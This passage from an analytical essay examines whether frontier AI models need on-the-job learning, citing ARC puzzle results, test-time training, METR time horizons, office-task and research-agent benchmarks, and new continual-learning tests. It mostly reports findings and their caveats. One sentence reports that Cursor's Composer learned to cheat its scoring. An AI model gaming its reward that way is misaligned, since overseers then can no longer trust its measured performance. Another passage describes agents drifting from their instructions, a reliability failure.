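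3. **Train a small add-on.** A few training steps adjust a LoRA add-on.
4. **Predict and vote.** The model answers several variants of the test puzzle, and a program turns the answers back to the original orientation. The three most common answers for each transformation go into a final vote, and the top two become the two attempts.
5. **Discard the add-on.** The next puzzle starts from the original weights.

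Three example pairs can produce 48 training exercises, from three choices of which pair to hold out, two orders for the remaining pairs, and eight ways to turn or mirror the grids. Five colourings of each exercise would make 240. Akyürek and colleagues allowed at most 250 per puzzle.

If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the add-on, training looks for the Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

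Σ loss(θ + Δ; d), over all practice exercises d

The model answers each puzzle with its adapted weights, θ + Δ, and then returns to its original weights, θ, so training on one puzzle doesn't make it forget what it already knew, but what it learns doesn't carry over to the next puzzle.

### What the extra training was worth

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the 8-billion-weight model solved 18.3% after fine-tuning alone and 47.1% with the whole procedure. The model had each puzzle's examples in its context in both cases, so for this model, seeing three examples was much less useful than also training on them.

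Some of the gain comes from voting, which doesn't change any weights. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a similar system from the competition team MindsAI. It reports that voting across variants multiplied the team's score on the private puzzles by 2.6, and that training on each puzzle multiplied it by a further 3.

Akyürek and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using a 1-billion-weight model and 80 of the puzzles. Without the rotated and recoloured variants, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, a drop of 55%. It solved 11 fewer when trained on single pairs, without other examples in the context. The method worked best when the exercises taught the model to use the examples in its context, so it didn't replace in-context learning.

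Akyürek and colleagues also trained one add-on with all the puzzles together, instead of a new one for each. The model then solved seven fewer. They suspect that the rules it learned conflicted, because every puzzle looks like a set of coloured grids and the model can't easily tell which rule applies to which puzzle.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of mostly verbal task, a shared add-on instead did better than separate ones. Training on ten examples of each kind raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Written instructions distinguish these tasks, and training on one can help with another, as when practice on ordering five objects also helped with ordering three. Office work is probably more like this than like ARC, since people who want an invoice usually ask for one by name. But the shared add-on learned all the tasks at once, so the experiment didn't test whether it would forget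 early tasks while learning later ones.

The gains on BIG-Bench Hard were uneven too. Twelve of the 27 tasks improved by at least 2%, and two got worse by at least that much. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues think the training helps most when a task follows a clear pattern and least when it needs a multi-step calculation, though they call this an open question.

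Combining the method with programs that search for the rule raised the public ARC score to about 62%, slightly above the average person's score. The same combination scored 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers don't publish. The researchers suggest that these hidden puzzles may differ more from the training material than the public ones do. They also say that they tuned their settings on some public puzzles and that Llama might have seen public puzzles before.

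### Competition entries

Training on each test puzzle, known as test-time training, became standard in the ARC Prize, an annual contest that limits computing power. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), entries that did this raised the best ARC-AGI-1 scores from roughly 20–30% to above 40% in 2024. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top score in both 2024 and 2025.

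The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53%, MindsAI with 12.64%, and the fourth-place team with 6.67%. NVARC had built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and generated more than 100,000 artificial puzzles for training beforehand. The ARChitects had switched to a model that repeatedly revises the uncertain parts of its answer.

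These entries combined several techniques, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training on each puzzle. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*. They tried 20 combinations of pretraining and per-puzzle training on each of two small models, VARC (which treats a grid as a picture) and the Tiny Recursive Model. They reset the model before every new puzzle.

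More training on each puzzle improved scores in every comparison. Increasing it from about 15,000 presentations of an example pair to about 300,000 typically added 6 points for VARC and 5 for the Tiny Recursive Model. With the longer training, VARC took almost 200 hours on one graphics processor to get through all 400 puzzles, or about half an hour per puzzle, up from two or three minutes. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

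The figure of 300,000 reflects low sample efficiency. A person usually sees the rule after looking at three pairs, while these models went through each pair, in different variants, about 100,000 times. Patel's complaint that models learn little from each example fully applies to them. The method is still workable because a program can easily produce the variants, since rotating or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its logic.

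### Tiny models that learn only puzzles

Puzzle solvers turned out to need less prior training than most people expected. Liao and Gu's CompressARC has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle as a randomly initialized network and trains on that puzzle alone for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that the shortest description that reproduces the known grids will also fill in the missing one sensibly. The network receives a block of random numbers, z, and turns it into a complete set of grids. Training minimises

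L = (information stored in z) + (errors on the known grids)

If z is pure noise, it stores nothing and the first term is zero. Each fact the network keeps about the puzzle increases that term, so a fact is worth keeping only if it removes many errors.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it is above, below, left or right of the centre. After 50 steps, the network had drawn the lines. After 200, it was filling the spaces with blobs of colour, and after 350 it had matched colours to directions. Liao and Gu found that z held the positions of the lines and a small table linking directions to colours, which is close to how a person would state the rule. They call this a lucky run, because in some repeats the network dropped one of these pieces, and it usually failed when it did.

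Although the network wasn't pretrained, Liao and Gu built in the assumption that turning a grid or swapping its colours doesn't change the puzzle's logic, and they gave the network operations such as shifting everything by one cell. They chose what to build in using the public training puzzles. A standard image network without these built-in features, also trained only on the target puzzle, solved 0.75% of puzzles. CompressARC can continue a pattern over a short distance, but its design generally prevents it from doing so over a long one, so it gets the edges of some puzzles right and guesses the middle.

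The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and improves a draft answer up to 16 times. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, or about 100,000 times as many, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

However, TRM can only solve the kind of puzzle it has trained on, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for ARC, Sudoku and mazes. The design that was best at Sudoku solved 87.4% of hard Sudokus but 0.0% of mazes. Another design, which combined information across the grid differently, solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes.

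TRM also depends on having trained on the puzzles it must solve. In the usual set-up, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, the example pairs are part of the training data, and the model isn't given them when it answers. It receives the new input and a label it has learned for that puzzle, which is its only link to the examples. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the published version it tested needs these labels. A puzzle that arrives after training has no label, so the model must be trained again. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck instead showed TRM each test puzzle only after pretraining, and its best score was 37.5%, compared with 19.6% without pretraining.

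These models are good evidence that training aimed directly at one narrow weakness can fix it cheaply. They provide little evidence about making a system's abilities more even, since TRM would score respectably on puzzles and zero on reading, programming and conversation.

### How frozen models overtook them

Large language models caught up quickly. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 at a high computing setting. Catching up on ARC-AGI-2 took about a year. The table lists scores from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey by Jolicoeur-Martineau, Chollet and colleagues, and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some scores come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so only the large differences matter.

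| System | Reported | Trains on the test puzzles' examples? | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | October 2025 | no | 3.0% |
| TRM | October 2025 | yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | no | 16.0% |
| NVARC | November 2025 | yes | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | no | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from Poetiq | late 2025 | no | 54% |
| Several models combined | March 2026 | no | 72.9% |
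| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | no | 90.4% |

The comparison is unfair to the contest entries on cost. NVARC cost about 20 cents a puzzle, while Poetiq's harness cost $31 and the combination of models cost $38.90, nearly 200 times as much as NVARC. That gap later shrank. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that GPT-5.6 passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost per puzzle.

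Reasoning models do some of what test-time training does, but in text rather than by updating weights. They propose a rule, check it against the example pairs and revise it if an output doesn't match. Chollet and colleagues call any such cycle a refinement loop and count test-time training as one kind. These loops can take a lot of text. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 used 138,000. Poetiq's harness, which runs outside the model, adds more rounds of proposing, checking and revising.

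On ARC puzzles, a model could hold its temporary work in changed weights, but written reasoning worked as well or better. This depends on having example pairs that immediately expose a wrong rule, and a model drafting a funding request has nothing similar to check against. A leading model might also do still better with per-puzzle training. The systems in the table that used it were small, and none of these sources reports a test on a leading commercial model.

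The puzzles also show how much the line between knowledge gaps and architectural gaps depends on the learner. Three examples in the prompt were usually enough for Claude Opus 5 but usually not for Akyürek and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model.

Part of the improvement probably came from training before release. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colours, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training, whether by accident or on purpose, but they can't say how much this raised the score. Familiarity with the format and the usual kinds of rule might explain results on private puzzles, though memorised answers wouldn't.

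They conclude from this that progress depends both on results that can be checked, as Toner also thinks, and on pretraining that covers the field well enough. They argue that people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in the same way, and that this difference is why AI is said to have "jagged intelligence". On that account, unevenness depends on the training data and the available checks, and being unable to learn after release would matter mainly because the model's training data would stay the same.

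### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a different format. The player enters a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1%.

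The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, it compares the number of actions the system took with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. This scoring penalizes a system that tries everything until something works, and its percentages can't be compared with those for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

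Scores rose quickly with each new release. According to Alberto, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The model's weights were the same with both harnesses, but the harnesses kept the work from earlier moves differently. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes that last throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so they don't overflow the context window.

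The two headline figures also come from different settings for how long the model thinks, so the fairer comparison is along each row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, keeping the reasoning added 36 points and cut the total bill from about $26,000 to $17,000. More effort raised the score a lot with the Standard harness, which discards the reasoning, but hardly at all with the harness that keeps it. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning has to work things out again, and more effort helps it do so, but ARC Prize's scores alone can't confirm this.

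OpenAI had made a similar argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title gives a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

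Both sides of the argument about notes can use this result. Patel doubts that text files can pass on what a worker has learned, and a very capable model did much worse with its own notes than with its full reasoning, even within a single game. But the full reasoning was also context, not a change to the weights, and with it the model matched people almost perfectly, which fits Amodei's and Lambert's view that enough of the right context can replace learning. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness carries lessons from one game to the next, so the result is better evidence about the first hour of a job than about the sixth month. Testing later months takes a longer sequence of related tasks.

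Organisers also had to decide which harnesses are fair. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through a harness that people had built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done the learning for the model. Chollet rules out harnesses like this, along with any that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the companies report the settings and the cost. By that standard Astra's higher score counts, but a comparison with a model that ran under the Standard harness doesn't.

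These gains may not extend to unfamiliar games in general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 describes a test on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with two rivals, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

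## Have the gaps closed while models stayed frozen?

Leading models have improved greatly since Patel published his first essay on learning in June 2025. With few exceptions, such as Cursor's Composer, they did this without training on their own work after release, which makes the period a rough natural experiment. If a weakness disappeared under these conditions, models didn't need to learn on the job to overcome it. For example, frozen models went from failing almost all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to solving about 90% of them. A weakness that survived is harder to interpret, because a lack of experience is only one possible cause.

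### Longer software tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it describes paying skilled professionals to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and recording how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

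p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours and b = 1 (an invented value), the agent would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour ones.

METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours, more than nine times as long. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

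The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons' exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4's anywhere from about 45 minutes to almost four hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4's horizon was already above 30 minutes, so this doesn't explain the rise since then.

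The choice of people matters more for Patel's argument, which is about employees six months into the job. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace eight hours of work by someone who knows the firm.

Horizons can also rise while a system stays just as uneven. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours for programming and ten minutes for filling in online forms. A year later, both are eight times as long, at 16 hours and 80 minutes. The programming horizon is still 12 times the other one, and the difference has grown from less than two hours to more than 14.

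METR found something like this pattern in other fields, with similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, but that doesn't establish whether the range narrowed between 2025 and late 2026. Abilities were uneven even among software tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

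### Office work on a computer

Office tasks are a harder test of whether the gains in software extend to other work. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the rules, match receipts in an email account with charges on a bank statement, and respond to a message that arrives while it works.

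Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a system must pass every checkpoint to fully complete a task, while the partial score gives credit for those it passes. In June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

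Random slips can't explain both of the newer scores. If the agent passed each checkpoint independently 54.8% of the time, it would fully complete fewer than one task in ten million. Its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. This may be partly because an early mistake spoils later steps, but some tasks were also much harder for agents than for people. Of the tasks a person can finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, one travel website has a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent takes a screenshot, decides to click the close button, and clicks where the button used to be.

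XLANG Lab blames the agents' failures on poor task tracking and skipped checks, not on a lack of basic computer skills. The agents forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and fixing them. This diagnosis points mostly to unreliability and poor judgement.

A lack of experience may have contributed more than this diagnosis suggests. In the expense task, the agent must find the employee's details in an old report. An assistant that had filed last month's claim would already have them, along with the account codes. But the benchmark starts every task afresh, so it can't measure how much experience with earlier claims would help.

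Scores have risen since. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% full completion and a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic reported these figures after modifying the tasks and the grading, so they aren't directly comparable with June's. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Simular's agent Sai had a similar partial score, 73.0%, but completed only about 28% of the tasks. Agents have probably improved a lot at this kind of work within a few months, but they still often fail to finish it.

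### Research without an answer key

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Success rates on OpenAI researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

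OpenAI links the need for help to task complexity and doesn't name a deeper cause. A researcher might step in to supply a fact about the company's systems, overrule a bad decision, or restart a stuck agent. The first would be a knowledge gap, and the others probably wouldn't, but OpenAI's figure counts them all together.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests such as METR's give a misleading impression of this kind of work. According to Naam, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the slower growth to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to exclude because their tasks need a clear pass or fail. Researchers may also have been giving agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold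 down the success rate.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what goes wrong. They took the main questions from two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

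Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their weakness was deciding what to do. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers made largely the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

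Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of them describe this as faulty reasoning or getting locked into an early conclusion. They also report a reliability problem: the agents gradually stopped following instructions about page limits and how to divide their time. They don't name missing experience as a cause.

Some of their evidence suggests that saving experience as notes wouldn't have helped much. The agents repeatedly received sound criticism within the same project and made poor use of it. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by Epoch researchers in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 attempts. However, the AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and human researchers learn to tell these apart partly by having papers rejected over many years. A model that could learn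 this distinction in its weights might do better.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, as they point out. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

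METR has since found a similar division. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much like Toner, MIT Technology Review attributes this to reinforcement learning working less well where results are hard to check.

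### New releases as slow learning

These models arguably did learn from deployment, through their developers. Users run into a failure, the developer collects examples or builds similar exercises, and the next model trains on them. METR's record of updates lists five new Anthropic models between August 2025 and May 2026, or about one every two months. The weekly or daily fine-tuning that Kokotajlo imagines would speed up the same cycle.

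For skills that many customers need, waiting for the next model may work better than teaching the current one. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, they would quadruple in the six months that Patel gives a new employee to learn the job. The rise in scores on *OSWorld 2.0* may be another example, because developers could see from the public benchmark what agents were doing badly. They could also train for the benchmark itself, so better scores don't necessarily mean equal progress on other office work.

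The cycle helps Toner's colleague in the finance office much less. A new model might read the university's forms more accurately, but its developer probably doesn't know the office's unwritten rules and would have little reason to put them into a model used by millions of others. For the office, each release is like replacing the assistant with a more capable newcomer who inherits a folder of notes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the job a capable newcomer can do on the first day.

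### Patel's forecasts so far

Patel and Bricken disagreed about how much white-collar work AI would take over if progress stopped in mid-2025. Progress continued, so nobody can check either forecast.

Computer use allows a better check. In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel reports that Bricken and Sholto Douglas expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "go do my taxes", and the agent would collect the receipts, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel bet against this, and his doubts look justified. An agent that completes 41.7% of much shorter tasks in its own developer's test is not reliable in that sense.

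That does little to support his argument about learning, because his reasons here were all problems with training before release. He pointed out that an agent must work for two hours before anyone can score the attempt, that developers have no huge archive of recorded computer use to train on, and that even simple ideas take years to get working.

Patel gives even odds that an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028. Kokotajlo replied that he expects AI to program better than the best people at around the same time. The 2026 results suggest the two may not arrive together. With an 89-day doubling time, a 16-hour software horizon would reach 40 hours, a full working week, in about four months. Yet in XLANG Lab's June results, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed any office task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

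It is too early to check Patel's prediction that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also predicted that companies would release a broken early version long before then. Composer, which trains on data from its users and learned to cheat its scoring, fits that description fairly well.

Patel also expected that without progress on continual learning, models would do many subtasks but wouldn't work as employees. At AI companies, agents have become very useful without it. By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, although people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October and was told that research there also advances mainly through AI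 assistance rather than fully autonomous work. This fits Patel's expectation, but the same would happen if agents could learn and still lacked judgement.

METR's review also supports part of Kokotajlo's case for an earlier date. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Both numbers are very uncertain, and Anthropic had most of the key evidence removed from the public report. METR warns that its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to verify. Finding a new way for models to learn is more like the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at, so faster progress on checkable tasks may not bring it much closer.

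## How can the abilities of a system that keeps learning be measured?

Most published AI scores describe a system that begins each task with no memory of the last one. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) compares this to a person whose life restarts every time they do something. If an assistant learns at work, its score at release does not describe the system people are using six months later.

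Suppose an office tests its AI assistant when it arrives and again after six months. On the second date, the office also tests a copy with the original weights and no stored notes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ability | At release | After six months | Copy that learned nothing, same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders (daily practice) | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Travel claims (monthly practice) | 60 | 70 | 65 |
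| Letters in French (no practice) | 70 | 55 | 70 |

The modest rise in the average, from about 63 to 70, combines a large gain, a small gain and a loss in the separate rows. The last column shows that the second set of questions about orders and claims was slightly easier, so 5 points of each gain didn't come from learning. The forgetting matrix is a similar table without that column.

With more test dates, each row becomes a learning curve, which plots the score for one ability against the amount of experience. One assistant might reach 85 after 20 purchase orders and another after 2,000, which would matter a lot to an employer. The office has to switch learning off during each test, or the assistant will learn from the test questions.

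The French row is there to catch changes in work the assistant hasn't practised. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has a related test for agents that carry out household activities. An agent does two basic tasks, then attempts a harder one that combines actions from two to four categories of basic task. The researchers compare this attempt with one made without practice. The design can show whether practice carries over to related work, but a tester would also need unrelated tasks to find out whether the agent had become worse at something else.

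### Subtracting what the system could already do

A tester can't get a learning curve by putting existing test questions in a row. Asawa gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose questions are independent, so solving the first doesn't help with the fifth. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) therefore built new sequences of tasks for *Continual Learning Bench*. The system must have plenty of room to improve, the tasks must share a hidden pattern that it can discover, and it must get some feedback to learn from.

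Sample efficiency is hard to measure in models that have trained on most of the internet. Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons" and objects that existing tests don't treat sample efficiency as a basic requirement. To count how many examples a system needs, a tester has to know roughly how many it has already seen. If a model improves sharply after three examples, it may have learned quickly, or it may have recognised something it saw thousands of times in pretraining.

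One of the six tasks has the agent answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. Asawa and colleagues disguised the column names and stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

An agent that already knows the database might need one query to count the verified purchases of electronics and score 0.93, while an agent new to the database that needs three queries would score 0.80. After question 20, the researchers change the database. For example, they add a column of updated prices but leave the old one in place, so a query that used to be correct still runs but returns outdated prices.

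To separate learning from starting skill, Asawa and colleagues run each system with its memory and again with its memory wiped before every question. The difference is the gain, which they divide by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness averaged about 0.55 with memory and 0.21 without. The maximum is 1, so its normalised gain was 0.35 / 0.79, or about 44%.

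The system with the highest average gain was simpler. It was the same model with its entire history left in the context, and it achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. Dividing the published totals by each task's maximum gives this profile for it:

| Task | Score without memory (% of maximum) | Score with memory (% of maximum) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 43 | 83 | 71 |
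| Answering database questions | 16 | 38 | 25 |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 22 | 41 | 24 |
| Fixing bugs in two code repositories | 37 | 51 | 23 |
| Estimating survival from biased medical studies | 18 | 24 | 7 |
| Playing poker against opponents with fixed habits | 28 | 30 | 3 |

Keeping records probably explains much of the sales gain. Each year, the agent receives one shop's sales for the past year, and the company throws older data away, so an agent that saves the files has more to work with. Poker requires the agent to work out an opponent's strategy, and the medical studies require it to reconcile conflicting evidence. The gains on these tasks are too small to distinguish from chance. The bug-fixing task is a doubtful test of learning, because both repositories are public and a model may have seen the fixes in pretraining. That would raise the score it gets without memory and leave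 it less to learn.

A system can have a large gain from learning and still have a low final score. On the medical studies, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems and the lowest final score, because it did so badly without notes. In poker, the same system won about 115 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) with its notes and 317 without them.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the ACE playbook, which had helped on simulated apps, achieved 8.6% of the possible gain at $62.80 a run, while the full history achieved 20.1% at $18.40. But Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, matched the full history with 20.2%, so the conclusion is too broad. The sequences are also short, with 12 to 120 items each, and Asawa accepts that longer ones might be harder for a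 system that never discards anything.

The published error ranges are probably too narrow because they reflect only the variation between runs with memory. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with memory but only once without. Gain also includes every effect of the saved text, useful or not. Jia and Li's driving tests showed that irrelevant text can change how cautiously a model acts, so adding runs with irrelevant notes would make the measure more reliable.

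When a task changes partway through, a system's gain can be split into two parts. Performance on the first question after the change shows how well old knowledge carries over, and performance on later questions shows how well the system adapts. Asawa and colleagues call these parts stability and plasticity. They found that some systems, including ACE, gained almost nothing on the first question after a change.

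Their example of poor stability comes from the sales task. After a forecast scored 0.945, the model decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year with no growth. This scored 0.936. The model then decided it had predicted too few, and its next forecast rose to 580 a year by 2040. Asawa thinks the model forgot the first lesson when it learned the second. The feedback may be as much the cause, because the model got a single score for 75 forecasts and nothing specific to the bed.

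### An exam with five linked levels

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on work that is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task is a ladder of five linked assignments. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists which bug fixes made since that version affect the chip. At the second level, it uses the list to explain errors in a counter. At the fifth, it reruns its earlier tests on an older chip and writes a notice for customers.

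An agent reaches the next level of a ladder only if an AI grader finds that its work meets every item on a checklist. The researchers tested 17 configurations, combining 11 models with four harnesses. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. Under one rule, an agent could submit its work once per level. Under the other, an agent that failed learned which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could revise and resubmit its work.

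| Model in Claude Code | Rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All 600 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | One submission | 79.2% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Feedback and retry | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One submission | 65.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Feedback and retry | 74.2% | 48.3% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 19.2% | 40.2% |

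Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of levels and 23.3% of full ladders. Feedback and a retry helped 16 of the 17 configurations, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The exam covers 12 professional fields, but its creators published no scores by field, so it doesn't yet provide a capability profile. Scores by field would be rough anyway, because each field has only 7 to 13 ladders.

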